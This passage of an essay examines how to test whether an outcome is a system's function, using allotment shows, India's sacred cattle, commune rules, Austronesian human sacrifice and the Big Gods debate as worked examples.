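Alexander counted nine different meanings in his readers' comments. Most disagreements about the slogan come down to the following claims, which need different evidence.

| What someone might mean | Kind of claim | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The people in charge want this result. | Intention | Sometimes true, but the result alone is weak evidence. |
| The arrangement lasts because of this result. | Selected function | True only if the result has helped to keep or spread the arrangement. |
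| This result contributes to something larger. | Role function | Often true, but it does not explain why the arrangement exists. |
| The system restores this result after a disturbance. | Goal-direction | Plausible if something detects the change and corrects it. |
| The people in charge put up with this result. | Acceptance of a known effect | Often true when they know about it and could stop it. |
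| The system reliably produces this result. | A regularity | Often true, but "purpose" adds nothing. |

Beer's advice to start from the facts is compatible with all of these claims but establishes none of them. Dash assumes the claim about intention. Reddy combines several of the claims. He says that a system's purpose is the role it plays among other systems, what would be different without it, and the "implicit justification" for its continued existence. He gives the example of wings, which we know are for flight because of what they do. But wings also cast shadows, and watching a bird would not show which effect selection had favoured.

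Squishy Computer applies the slogan to systems that face selection, arguing that their purpose is to survive and propagate because systems that do not put survival first soon disappear. On this account, the purpose of wheat is to make more wheat, and the grain people eat is a by-product. Hofstetter's notes on *Thinking in Systems* record Meadows's milder claim that an important function of almost every system is to keep itself going.

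Survival is a poor candidate for a function, because everything that lasts has survived. A useful explanation identifies the effects that helped a thing last. Wheat, for example, feeds people. Farmers kept seed from plants that gave them plenty of grain and sowed it on more and more land, so the grain that people eat is a large part of the reason there is so much wheat. Likewise, a record showing that ministers kept a government office because it drafted their speeches would help explain why the office exists, but saying that it exists in order to exist would not.

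### Why the inference is tempting

Psychologists have found that people easily accept explanations by purpose, even when they know enough to reject them. Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston (2013) asked 80 physical scientists from leading American universities to judge one-sentence explanations as true or false. Some wrongly gave a purpose to something in nature, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had about three seconds for each sentence accepted 29% of these false explanations, while those who could take their time accepted 15%. The hurried scientists still did well on control sentences, so they were not simply guessing. Students and members of the public accepted more of the false explanations than the scientists.

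Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency but does not remove it. In 2018 Pascal Wagner-Egger and colleagues examined whether it is linked to belief in conspiracy theories. Among about 150 Swiss students, those who accepted more purposes in nature also tended to believe more conspiracy theories. In a French survey of more than 1,200 people, creationists were more inclined to believe in conspiracies. The researchers found both links among more than 700 people surveyed online. The links were fairly modest, and correlations like these cannot show whether one belief leads to the other.

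Neither team tested how people judge hospitals or governments. Julian Jara-Ettinger and Yarrow Dunham come closer with their proposal of an "institutional stance", which suggests that people often predict each other's behaviour from roles and rules, without working out what anyone believes or wants. A diner expects the waiter to bring the bill whether or not the waiter likes his job. People make sense of such roles by thinking about what the institution is for. This usually works well, since people set up restaurants to serve meals. If Jara-Ettinger and Dunham are right, the slogan may appeal to people because it extends this useful habit to effects that none of the roles are there to produce, such as a bus's exhaust.

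People also tend to pick the effect that angers them most. When Alexander searched X for uses of the slogan, he found mostly general praise for it. Most of the specific examples accused the people behind some system of wanting its worst result. One of his readers said the purpose of American criminal justice was to imprison too many people, especially people of colour, while a post on X used the same reasoning to say it was to let dangerous criminals go free. The defender at sablegm objected that a few posts cannot show how common such misuse is, because nobody had counted. That is fair, but the two examples do show that the slogan can support opposite conclusions about the same system.

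### Blame, justification and reform

Beer knew that people can do harm without intending it. In *The Culpabliss Error* he described a Canadian province where legislators wanted to protect women who hitch-hiked alone, and passed a law requiring courts to accept a woman's word if she accused a driver of rape. According to Beer, only an idiot would then have offered a woman a lift, so the law left women stranded by the roadside. He said that the legislators had tried to protect women and had ignored a perfectly predictable consequence. He did not conclude that stranding women was their purpose.

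Beer coined the word "culpabliss" to mean culpable ignorance of consequences. He complained that law and ethics tie guilt too closely to intention, which lets managers and ministers escape blame by saying they never meant any harm. His worst example was a young man sent to prison for a fairly small offence, when everyone in the field knew that other prisoners would rape him there. If Beer was right about what officials knew, we can blame those who allowed it without showing that they wanted it or that prisons persist because of it.

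An effect can explain why an institution survives even if nobody is to blame for that effect, because nobody knew about it or could have stopped it. A claim about function therefore cannot settle who is to blame. That depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they would have had to sacrifice to do it.

Having a function does not justify a system either. A protection racket may last because it keeps other gangs out of the neighbourhood, but the shopkeepers who pay for it would still be better off with honest police. Reddy's phrase "implicit justification" is misleading for this reason. Even so, one of Alexander's readers made a good case for finding out what a system does before changing it, since some of its unofficial effects may be worth keeping. A village post office may lose money on stamps but be the only place where anyone would notice that an old man had not come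 in that week. A council that knows this could arrange for someone to call on him if it closes the post office.

Knowing what keeps an arrangement going helps reformers predict resistance. A city that buys electric buses gets rid of the exhaust without removing anyone's reason to ride the bus. But closing a committee that has outlived its job takes away its members' pay, so they will probably find reasons to continue. In *Syntegration*, Beer suggested designing such a committee from the start to "self-destruct" once it had done its job.

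## How to test whether an outcome is a function

A reformer might expect a committee to resist closure because it pays its members. The reformer then needs evidence for both premises that Kincaid distinguished: that the committee pays its members, and that the pay helps keep it open. Researchers often have plenty of evidence for the first premise and none for the second.

In the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a student recalls a commercial that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. She adds that social class turned out to explain the link. Erik Olin Wright replied that this was not really a functional explanation. Even if breakfast did raise marks, that would only be an effect of breakfast. A functional explanation would say that children eat breakfast because it raises their marks, and somebody would have to show how better marks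 lead to more breakfasts.

For an example that involves both premises, suppose that many English allotment societies, whose members rent small plots to grow vegetables, hold a show every August. A sociologist thinks the shows have lasted because they attract new members.

### Stating the claim in advance

Before collecting evidence, the researcher should write down each part of her claim. The practice is a society's annual public show. The effect is that people join the society within a year of visiting. The beneficiaries are the existing members, who split a fixed rent and so pay less when every plot has a tenant. The boundary is the single society, and the period is 1980 to 2010.

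She needs to define the practice so that she can't count a barbecue as a show whenever that suits her. She also needs to set a boundary, or she could overlook that a show only takes members from the next village, which helps one society but not gardening in the county. The period matters because the shows may have begun for quite different reasons.

The beneficiaries are the easiest part to leave vague. *Sociocultural Systems*, an essay on Merton, notes that a custom can serve some groups and not others. Merton provisionally assumed that widespread and lasting customs do more good than harm. But nobody knows how to weigh the members' lower rent against the volunteers' lost weekend, and even a correct total would not identify whose benefit keeps the show going.

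In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, Sober similarly stresses the need to specify exactly which proposition an evolutionary explanation is meant to address. The need for members might explain why societies hold some public event, but not why they hold a show in August rather than a plant sale in May.

### Does the practice have the effect?

The sociologist could ask new members how they heard of the society, but a lottery would be a better test. If a county federation can pay for only 30 of 60 shows and chooses them by lot, she can compare how many people later join the societies that received funding and those that didn't.

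Checking whether the shows bring in members can disprove the claim but cannot prove it. If the shows have never brought in a member, new members cannot be the reason they have lasted. If they do bring in members, that may be the reason, but so may many other things, such as the large amount of jam the shows sell. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this an asymmetry of evidence. They argue that evidence about what a practice does can only ever be circumstantial evidence about why it is there.

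Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa give an example from research on organisations, which finds that firms sometimes adopt formal policies they never carry out. Such policies cannot have spread by making firms more efficient. But they add in a note that an unused policy may still protect the firm's leaders from lawsuits. Finding no effect therefore rules out only the function that the researcher tested.

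A study of whether a society's show attracts members has to cover the right period, because a show that attracts nobody today may have lasted until recently because it used to attract people. The study also has to be large enough to detect a small effect. If a show brings in one person a year, and membership rises and falls by ten for other reasons, comparing a few societies will probably miss the effect. A committee may also keep its show going because it wrongly believes that the show attracts members, which would be an intentional explanation.

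### Does the effect keep the practice going?

According to AcaWiki, Kincaid suggested borrowing a method from biologists, who check whether a trait occurs in the environments where it would be useful. Some allotment societies have ten-year waiting lists, so a show can only make the list longer. If shows persist because they bring in new members, they should be rarer in these societies, or die out sooner. But societies with long waiting lists are mostly in big cities, where people may have less time to grow prize marrows, which could also make shows rarer. Steel raised this difficulty with second-order causal claims in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science*.

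Following the same societies through a change avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose that in 2005 one council starts a website that fills any empty plot within a week. The website is a functional equivalent of the show for recruiting members, but it doesn't change the prizes, the cakes or the rivalry. If the shows lasted because they filled plots, some should now lapse, and sooner than in districts without a website. If they all continue, filling plots is probably not what keeps them going now, though it may have been in 1985. The sociologist should also decide beforehand how long to wait, since a committee may keep running a show for years out of habit.

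She can also test the shows' resilience, rather than their history, by looking at what happens after an interruption. If floods cancel the shows for a few years, the societies that lost the most members as a result should be the most eager to restart them.

The timing has to fit as well. A show that first opened to the public in 1995 cannot have survived until then by attracting visitors. If committees are responding to results, they should be more likely to drop the show after several years when nobody joined.

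Finally, she can look for the mechanism. If committees kept the shows in order to fill plots, she should find that reason in their minutes. If societies without shows ran out of members, she should find that they closed rather than changed their policy.

*Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* argues that establishing any causal claim requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. That is sensible here because the minutes might record a concern that never changed a vote, and a correlation might be due to a common cause.

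### Rival explanations

The sociologist also needs to know what she would expect to see if she were wrong. Each rival explanation makes predictions of its own.

| Rival | Why the shows might last | What would separate it from the function |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Members enjoy competing, and the new members are a bonus. | The shows go on after the website fills the plots, and return after a flood. |
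| Inertia | Nobody has got round to stopping them. | The shows go on after the website starts, but few return after a flood. |
| Chance | The societies with shows happened to be lucky. | The pattern does not recur in other counties or decades. |
| Common cause | Retired members have time to run shows and also to recruit their friends. | The link disappears among societies with equally many retired members. |
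| Hidden intention | The chairman sells seeds and wants customers. | He backs anything that sells seeds, even if it attracts no members. |
| Coercion | The council requires a show as a condition of the lease. | The shows stop when the council drops the condition, although they still attract members. |

Inertia is easy to mistake for a hidden function. The seminar notes quote the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought that if people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for an arrangement, and it continues when those reasons do not apply, some unrecognised consequence is probably causing it. But people also give poor reasons for their habits, so while this pattern is a good reason to look for a function, there may not be one.

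Chance includes more than luck in a small sample. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa contrast selection with histories in which one thing merely followed another. The sociologist Jack Goldstone compares such histories to Dr Seuss stories. Practices can also spread because a successful group happens to have them, like the useless morning meeting that firms copied from a lucky rival. If other societies copied the show from a thriving one, they may also have copied the colour of its sheds.

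Even if the council forces societies to hold shows, the effect of the shows may still explain them, because the council's officers may have noticed that shows fill plots. The sociologist therefore has to ask why the council imposed the condition. Different explanations may also be true of different societies, and then the useful question is how many shows would have lapsed without the new members.

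### Choosing the effect afterwards

People in hot countries tend to eat spicier food, and many spices kill microbes. This led to a popular hypothesis that spicy cooking spread there because it protected people from infected food. In 2021 Lindell Bromham and colleagues tested this with more than 33,000 recipes from 70 cuisines and found little support for it.

Another team then tested whether spices protect against cancer, since several seem to have effects against it. *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* compared 36 countries and found that the rates of almost all gastrointestinal cancers were unrelated to how much spice people ate. It recommended looking elsewhere for the health reasons, "if any", behind the taste for spices.

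Trying a second benefit was fine because the team named it and reported that it had failed. It becomes a problem when researchers try many benefits and report only the one that works. If they test 20 imaginary benefits, each with an independent 5% chance of looking real by luck, the chance that at least one will look real is about 64%. Sober says that no single model decides whether a research programme succeeds or fails. He is right, but readers still need to know how many models have failed.

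A vague outcome is too easy to confirm, even within a single study. "Cohesion" could mean that people attend meetings, like each other, rarely argue, or feel free to argue openly, and at least one of these will probably go up. A precise measure may still be the wrong one. *Neighbours and relatives* acknowledges that counting the spices in a recipe may miss what matters, since a lot of chilli could protect people from microbes better than a little of many spices. Researchers can blame the measure after any failure, so doing so counts for little until it leads to a new test. *Neighbours and relatives* suggests making predictions about other ingredients that might kill microbes.

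Samples that contain only survivors can also mislead. Suppose that there were 100 allotment societies in 1980, and 75 of them held shows. Today 30 of the societies with shows and 10 of those without still exist, so both groups had the same 40% chance of surviving. A researcher who visited only the remaining 40 would find that most of them hold shows, and could wrongly conclude that shows help societies to last.

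### Societies that borrow from each other

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among several hundred peoples. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent, since some of the peoples might have got their customs from a common source. If one county federation told its 40 societies to start shows in 1950, those societies are closer to one independent case than to 40.

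The study of spices had the same problem. *Neighbours and relatives* explains that nearby countries share cuisine, climate, wealth and health. These shared features are enough to account for the correlations between spices, temperature, parasites and foodborne disease, even if spices never protected anyone. The 70 cuisines are therefore much weaker evidence than 70 separate experiments would be.

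Researchers can compare neighbours that differ, control statistically for distance and common ancestry, or count how often a practice arose or disappeared independently. These methods usually leave far fewer cases, sometimes too few to decide anything. They can also correct too much. If societies copied the show because they saw it attracted members, the copying is part of the process the sociologist is looking for. She would do better to find out which societies knew about their neighbours' shows, and whether those that copied them were the ones with empty plots.

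### The furnace problem

Two variables can be uncorrelated even when one affects the other. For example, a furnace heats a room, but its output may barely correlate with the room's temperature if a good thermostat holds that temperature steady. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that held one quantity steady against a randomly changing disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it directly affected and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it could not sense.

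In a heated house, the furnace's output would seem almost entirely related to the weather outside and unrelated to the indoor temperature. Collecting more data would not help, because a thermostat that works well removes the correlation with indoor temperature. The problem is familiar in industry. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) simulates factories to test methods of finding causes. When the controller is on, a disturbance can still be a cause of the outcome even though the data show no link between them, so the benchmark leaves such disturbances off its list of candidate causes.

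Suppose that allotment committees advertise their shows more when membership is falling. Membership stays at about 60 everywhere, and the sociologist finds no link between the size of a show and the number of members. She might conclude that shows don't attract anyone and reject the claim, even though the shows keep membership steady. If the committees react slowly, the biggest shows will coincide with the lowest membership, and the shows will look harmful. Such cases are a problem for the view that every causal claim needs a correlation, unless its defenders mean a correlation that would appear if somebody intervened.

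One remedy is to intervene. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that estimating the effect of a furnace would require an outside force to turn it on and off at random. The federation's lottery does this for the shows.

Kennaway describes another approach, which psychologists call the Test for the Controlled Variable. An investigator disturbs something that ought to change the outcome. If the outcome hardly moves, she looks for whatever changed to compensate. Suppose a factory closes and 15 members move away, but the committee then advertises the show in three newspapers, and membership is back to 60 within two years. This suggests that the committee was using the show to control membership, or something closely related, such as income from rent.

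The disturbance must not be too large or too sudden for the system to handle. If the whole village left, for example, no show could replace the lost members. The test can also help tell a controller from a marble in a bowl. A steady push keeps the marble off-centre for as long as it lasts, while a controller like the one in Kennaway's first simulation brings the quantity all the way back even as the push continues.

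### How far each result should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why some tests are much more useful than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sociologist initially gives her claim about the shows a probability of 10%. She thinks she would have a 90% chance of seeing a benefit if the claim were true. She thinks the chance would still be 50% if it were false, because many practices have some benefit that does not sustain them.

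If 100 of 1,000 claims like hers are true, she would see a benefit in 90 of them and in 450 of the 900 false ones. So if she sees a benefit, the probability that her claim is true is 90 out of 540, or about 17%.

Next she checks whether shows lapsed where the council's website took over filling plots. She thinks her claim has a 70% chance of passing this interruption test if it is true, since some committees would keep holding shows out of habit, and a 10% chance if it is false. Of the 540 claims, 63 true ones and 45 false ones would pass, so the probability that her claim is true is now 63 out of 108, or about 58%.

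The same result comes from multiplying odds:

1/9 × (0.9 / 0.5) × (0.7 / 0.1) = 1.4

Odds of 1.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 58%. Finding a benefit multiplies the odds by only 1.8, while the interruption test multiplies them by 7. If she had looked for a benefit and found none, the probability would have fallen from 10% to about 2%.

A critic could dispute each of these inputs. Someone who thinks that only 1% of such claims are true should put the probability at about 11% after both results. The 0.5 is too low if the sociologist would have accepted any benefit. If she was as likely to find a benefit when the claim was false as when it was true, finding one should not change her mind.

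The most important number is probably the 0.1, the probability that a false claim would pass the interruption test, because it measures how well the test rules out rival explanations. For example, the councils that built websites may also have had ageing gardeners who were giving up their shows anyway. If the probability were 0.4 instead, the final figure would be only about 26%. The 0.1 must also hold for false claims for which she has already seen a benefit. If one cause can produce both the benefit and the test result, she is partly counting the same evidence twice.

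### Invented origin stories

The starting probability depends on where a claim came from. Some philosophers get their claims from stories they know to be fictional about how a practice might have arisen. Edward Craig, for example, imagined a small community whose members need information about their surroundings. Somebody up a tree may see a danger that the people below cannot. The members would benefit from a way to mark out good informants and recommend them to each other. Craig proposed that the concept of knowledge meets this need, since saying that somebody knows something marks her as a person worth asking.

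Queloz, in *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*, argues that such stories work best as simplified models. He separates five claims that a story might support. For Craig's story they are roughly these:

1. Using the concept of knowledge marks out good informants.
2. Marking out good informants helps people to pool information.
3. So using the concept helps people to pool information.
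4. The concept is resilient because it does this.
5. The concept has persisted because it did this in the past.

The first three claims describe an effect and a need that it meets. The fourth is about what would happen if people began to drop the concept. Queloz is more cautious than Pettit here, and claims only that there would be some pressure to keep the concept, which might not be enough. Only the fifth claim is about history. Craig wanted to make it, and held that real societies had the needs he described. Queloz says that readers who find too little evidence for this need not think less of the story, because its main use is to help people notice functions.

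He also thinks such a story is some evidence that a practice has the effect, because it presents something like the practice as indispensable to any creature with certain needs. That is plausible for the concept of knowledge, since it is hard to imagine people pooling information without some way to mark out good informants. It is much less plausible for allotment shows, because a plant sale would fill the plots too. But claims that a practice is indispensable are harder to test. Every community may have a concept of knowledge, for example, which would leave none without it for comparison.

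Some functional explanations predict that the people involved will not mention the function. In Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness, a community needs its members to share accurate information, but each of them is sometimes tempted to lie or not bother to find out the truth. The sharing is stable only if people value the truth for its own sake. They will then say, and mean, that they tell the truth because it is right, so interviews can't refute Williams's account. A researcher could instead check whether groups whose members depend heavily on each other's reports, such as mountain rescue teams, are harder on members who lie than other groups are.

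## Tests on ritual, sacrifice and belief in punishing gods

Hindu farmers say they spare their cattle because the cow is sacred. In *The Cultural Ecology of India's Sacred Cattle* (1966), the anthropologist Marvin Harris argued that the ban on killing cattle persists because it helps people farm. He believed the farmers were sincere but doubted that their reason explained why the ban had lasted.

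Oxen pulled most of India's ploughs, and farmers needed cows to breed them. Cattle also gave milk, and their dung was used as fuel and fertiliser. They mostly ate straw and roadside grass. Harris thought the ban mattered most in a drought. A hungry family that ate its cattle would get through the month, but when the rains returned it would have nothing to plough with and might lose its farm.

Harris later wrote that India's farms, about 60 million of them, would need 120 million draught animals at two each, but had only about 80 million. The economist Alan Heston replied in 1971 that farmers could breed as many oxen from about 30 million fewer cows, which would leave more fodder for the rest. Harris answered that many of these "surplus" cows belonged to poor families with only one or two animals.

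In the 1970s Harris studied the sex ratios of cattle in India. In part of Kerala, in the far south, farmers had little use for oxen, and there were 67 male calves under a year old for every 100 females. In Uttar Pradesh, in the north, farmers needed oxen for ploughing, and oxen outnumbered cows by about two to one. The Kerala farmers insisted they would never kill a calf, and said the males were weaker. Harris concluded that they were letting unwanted males starve. In 1982 he, A. Vaidyanathan and K. N. Nair published a comparison that covered more of India.

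These figures are good evidence that farmers keep the animals they need, but the farmers' own choices are enough to explain that. If a farmer in Kerala can get rid of a calf he doesn't want despite the ban, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh would presumably keep a calf he wants even if there were no ban. The religious doctrine is the same in both states, so it can't explain why their herds differ.

The sex ratios therefore do not establish even the first half of Harris's claim, that the ban protects farming. A better test would be whether Hindu farmers were more likely than their Muslim or Christian neighbours to still have oxen after a drought. The second half of the claim is that the ban persists because it protects farming. Harris suggested that families who ate their cattle lost their farms, while families who kept the ban stayed on the land. That would be selection, but he did not show how often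 it happened.

### Strict rules in American communes

Some rules may help a group because they are unpleasant. Anyone can promise to work hard for a commune and then live off the other members, but someone who only wants free meals will probably not give up tobacco, private property and sex to get them. Demanding rules may therefore keep freeloaders out and give members a reason to trust each other. Researchers call this costly signalling.

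The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested the idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003). They studied 83 American communes of the nineteenth century, 30 religious and 53 secular. They searched historical records for burdensome demands on members, such as celibacy, plain clothing or limits on contact with outsiders, and compared the number of demands with how long each commune lasted. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands on average, and the more they demanded, the longer they tended to last. Among the secular communes, the number of demands was not clearly related to how long they lasted.

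One village in Indiana housed first a religious commune and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a group of German Protestants who had given up sex and private property, built it in 1814. In 1825 they sold it to the industrialist Robert Owen, who let in almost anyone. His secular community broke up within about two years, while the Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania and lasted until 1905.

Sosis and Bressler suggested that religious belief protects a rule from doubt. If a commune bans coffee to save money, its members can ask whether the saving is worth it. If they believe that God forbids coffee, they can't conclude from the commune's accounts that the rule has failed. This is plausible, but the communes also differed in other ways. For example, the Harmonists already shared a language and a faith when they arrived in America, while most of Owen's recruits had never met.

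The link could also run the other way. A commune that lasts fifty years has time to add rules, and it leaves more documents recording them. A failing commune may drop its rules. The Oneida Community in New York gave up group marriage in 1879, when it was already in trouble, and became a company in 1881.

Sosis and Bressler tested whether strict rules affect how long a commune survives, so their result also bears on why the rules persist. If celibacy helped keep the Harmonists together for another ten years, it also helped the rule of celibacy last that much longer. (It also left them without children, which eventually helped end the society.) Still, the members may have kept the rule because they thought God required it, and might have kept it just as long if it had done nothing for the group.

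### Human sacrifice and the family tree of cultures

The social control hypothesis holds that priests and chiefs used human sacrifice to terrify the people below them into obedience. Joseph Watts and colleagues tested it in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016). They studied 93 cultures that speak Austronesian languages, a family that spread from Taiwan across the Pacific and as far as Madagascar. Forty of them had practised human sacrifice, for instance at a chief's funeral or the launch of a new boat. The victims were typically of low status, such as slaves. Max Planck Society's *The dark side of religion* gives these figures:

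| Inherited differences in wealth and status | Cultures | With human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Moderate | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| High | 27 | 18 (67%) |

The table does not show whether chiefs gained power through sacrifice or needed power before they could sacrifice anybody. Many of the 93 cultures also inherited their customs from the same ancestors, so they are not independent cases.

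Watts and his colleagues dealt with both problems by using a family tree of languages. Linguists can work out how languages are related from basic words, such as those for "hand" and "eye", which people seldom borrow. Suppose islands P and Q have closely related languages, and island R's language is more distantly related. P has sacrifice and hereditary classes, Q has only sacrifice, and R has neither. The simplest history is that the shared ancestors of P and Q took up sacrifice after separating from R's ancestors, and that P developed classes later. But other histories are possible, since Q may once have had classes and lost them.

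A computer program evaluates such histories over the whole tree and estimates how often cultures gain and lose each of the two traits when the other is present and when it is absent, which gives eight rates. If sacrifice helps sustain inequality, cultures with sacrifice should lose inequality less often than cultures without it. Nobody knows the true tree, so the team ran the analysis on 4,200 likely ones.

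They found the predicted difference. Sacrifice also seemed to help turn moderate inequality into strict hereditary classes. However, Smithsonian magazine's *Human Sacrifices May Lie Behind the Rise of Ancient Social Status* reports that it had little effect on whether equal societies first became unequal. Watts explained that "there has to be power to start off with" for sacrifice to maintain it.

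The statistical support for the two traits having evolved together is modest. Xi'an (2016), in *reversible chain[saw] massacre*, a statistician's blog post, notes that the Bayes factor of 3.78 is not overwhelming, especially for such a simple model of history. If that figure is a plain ratio, it would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 79%. Users of this software often report twice the logarithm of the ratio instead, which would raise it to about 87%.

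### Do customs follow the language tree?

Islanders can copy a ritual from their neighbours as well as inherit it from their ancestors. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues warned in 2016 against rushing to apply methods from genetics to cultures, because competition between groups can spread particular customs across many groups. They wanted researchers to try the methods first on cases where the history is already known.

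Defenders of the methods can partly answer this. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which the program still recovered roughly the right language tree when cultures borrowed about 15% of the traits every thousand years. The Austronesian tree also agrees well with archaeological and genetic evidence about who settled which islands and when.

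Even a correct language tree may not match the history of a ritual. Evans and colleagues point out that it would make no sense to reconstruct the history of Christianity on the tree of Indo-European languages, because Christianity spread among peoples whose languages had separated long before. Charles Nunn and colleagues concluded from simulations that researchers should reconstruct a trait's history this way only if the trait almost certainly passed from ancestors to descendants. Critics replied that Nunn's team had assumed unrealistically high rates of borrowing. Whether a language tree is suitable probably depends on the custom. *Cultural transmission networks and clusters among Austronesian speaking peoples* found that some kinds of Austronesian custom pass from parent to daughter cultures more than others.

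Several members of the original team later used a newer method that allows for degrees of a trait and for the distance between islands. In *Coevolution of religious and political authority in Austronesian societies* (2022), Sheehan, Watts and colleagues studied 97 societies and found that religious and political authority probably each increased the other. They could not tell which came first, and acknowledged that a third factor might have raised both. The study was not about sacrifice, but it shows how hard it is to establish the direction of causation even with a good tree.

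Critics also disagree about who benefited. The scientist Peter Turchin, quoted in Zenpundit's *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society*, accepts that sacrifice may have helped god-kings to keep people down, but argues that extreme inequality destroyed cooperation and left early states open to revolt and conquest. This is compatible with Watts's result, because inequality remains when one stratified kingdom conquers another. Gray and Watts (2017) themselves say in *Cultural macroevolution matters* that sacrifice need not have been good for the whole group. It may also have worked differently elsewhere, since the Maya, Aztecs and Incas celebrated the sacrifice of captured rulers.

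The study's main result concerns the first half of a functional claim, that sacrifice helped to preserve inequality. It does not show the second half, that sacrifice persisted because it had this effect. The same model can estimate whether stratified cultures were slower to give up sacrifice, which would be some evidence for the second half. But even from a clear result, we could not tell whether the chiefs knew how sacrifice benefited them and ordered it for that reason.

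### Which came first, big gods or big societies?

Norenzayan's *Big Gods* (2013) argues that people who believe a god is watching them will cheat strangers less. Groups that believed in such gods could therefore grow larger and outcompete others. On this hypothesis, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large, complex societies arise.

Gray and Watts report a test of this on the Austronesian tree. More than two-thirds of the cultures believed in a spirit or ancestor that punished bad behaviour, and there was modest evidence that such beliefs helped political complexity develop. Only 6 of 96 cultures had a moralising high god, one who made or rules the world and enforces morality. These gods tended to appear after political complexity, mostly where people had early contact with Muslim traders.

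Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019), in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, used historical records from Seshat, a databank of past societies, instead of a tree. They coded 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years, with 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural punishment. In the 12 regions with suitable records, complexity grew faster before moralising gods first appeared than afterwards. They concluded that such gods usually appeared only once a society had more than about a million people, so the gods could not have been needed to build it.

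Two years later, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, showed that this conclusion depended on how gaps in the records were treated. Of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, 490 (61%) had no information about moralising gods. The original analysis had counted all of these as societies without such gods, and this was not reported in the paper.

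Suppose a region's record is marked "unknown" for ten centuries and "present" in the eleventh. Treating "unknown" as "absent" dates the start of belief in punishing gods to the eleventh century, although the belief could have begun at any time up to then. Nearly all the 12 regions had records like this, and only one, in China, had a known absence before the first known presence.

The gaps were also not random, because the databank usually relied on written evidence of belief, and large, complex societies are the ones that write. In Hawaii, moralising gods were first recorded when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although people there had probably believed in punishing spirits long before. Conquest made the problem worse, because a conquered region was recorded with the features of the whole empire. The recorded populations of three regions jumped from a few thousand to between 18 and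 22 million within a century, just before moralising gods were first recorded there.

When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance of moralising gods back by a century, the result reversed, and complexity grew faster after the gods appeared. When they left out the six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the gods, growth before and after did not clearly differ in the remaining six. When they dropped the unknown cases, moralising gods seemed likely even in quite simple societies.

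This is a strong case against the original conclusion but a weak one for the opposite. Almost all the observations with any information recorded that moralising gods were present. An analysis that uses only those observations can hardly show when such gods were absent, so the records are not enough to establish the order of events.

The original team's reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* (Springer Nature Communities), objected that the critics had mishandled cases in which moralising gods are known to have spread from societies that were already complex. Moving a god's arrival back a century is indeed wrong if historians know which army brought it. But a region that got its gods and its government from the same empire is poor evidence about either hypothesis, because it does not show what made the empire grow.

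### The retraction and what followed

Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. According to the notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2021), they accepted that they should have labelled some unknown cases as "absent" or "inferred absent" in the databank, rather than converting them during the analysis. They said their refined data still strongly supported their conclusions, but the analyses had changed too much for the paper to stand. Bret Beheim said he had objected less to the conclusion than to their failure to say how much data was missing.

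The team then published the corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022). With more data and a different method, they again found that the largest increases in complexity came before moralising gods. In a companion analysis, belief in supernatural punishment did not help to predict later complexity once other factors were taken into account, as Turchin explains in *Big Gods and Big Societies*. Farming and warfare seemed to have encouraged both complexity and belief, so common causes would explain the link between them. Turchin called the result a "decisive rejection" of the Big Gods theory.

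That claim was too strong. In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) criticized every stage of the work, from data coding to statistics, and argued that the question remained unresolved. Turchin replied that they did not understand the method. He argued that a theory in which gods cause complexity must be wrong if complexity changes first. But this argument works only if the dates are right. If complexity leads to writing, and writing leads to the first record of a god, the god will seem to arrive late however long people have believed in it. Michael Weissman, a commenter on Turchin's post, warned that researchers could identify the wrong cause if gaps in the data depend on the variables being studied.

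The original team answered another set of critics in *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward* (Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024). They repeated that they had tested the claim that moralising gods were decisive in the growth of complex societies, and had "found it wanting". As of 2026, the two sides still disagree about how to interpret the centuries for which the records don't show whether people believed in such gods, and more statistical analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle the question.

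The idea that moralising high gods helped the first large societies to form looks doubtful for a simpler reason. Gray and Watts point out that in a standard sample of the world's cultures, 32 of the 40 moralising high gods are Christian or Islamic, and the other eight come from related religions or may have been influenced by them. These religions go back only about 3,000 years, and large, complex societies existed long before that. Experiments suggest that thinking about such a god can make believers more cooperative today, but that cannot explain the rise of societies that existed before these religions. Belief in lesser punishing spirits may still have helped those societies to form, or moralising gods may have helped later empires to hold together.

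All these studies address the first half of the claim, that belief in punishing gods makes societies larger or more stable. They do not test whether the belief has lasted because of this effect. A researcher could investigate that by looking at places where courts and police have taken over deterring cheats. Norenzayan has suggested that this change helps explain why religion is weak in Scandinavia. But Scandinavians also became rich and well educated, so a researcher would need to find countries where courts became reliable while people were still poor, and see whether belief declined there too.

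## The news media: a function nobody chose?

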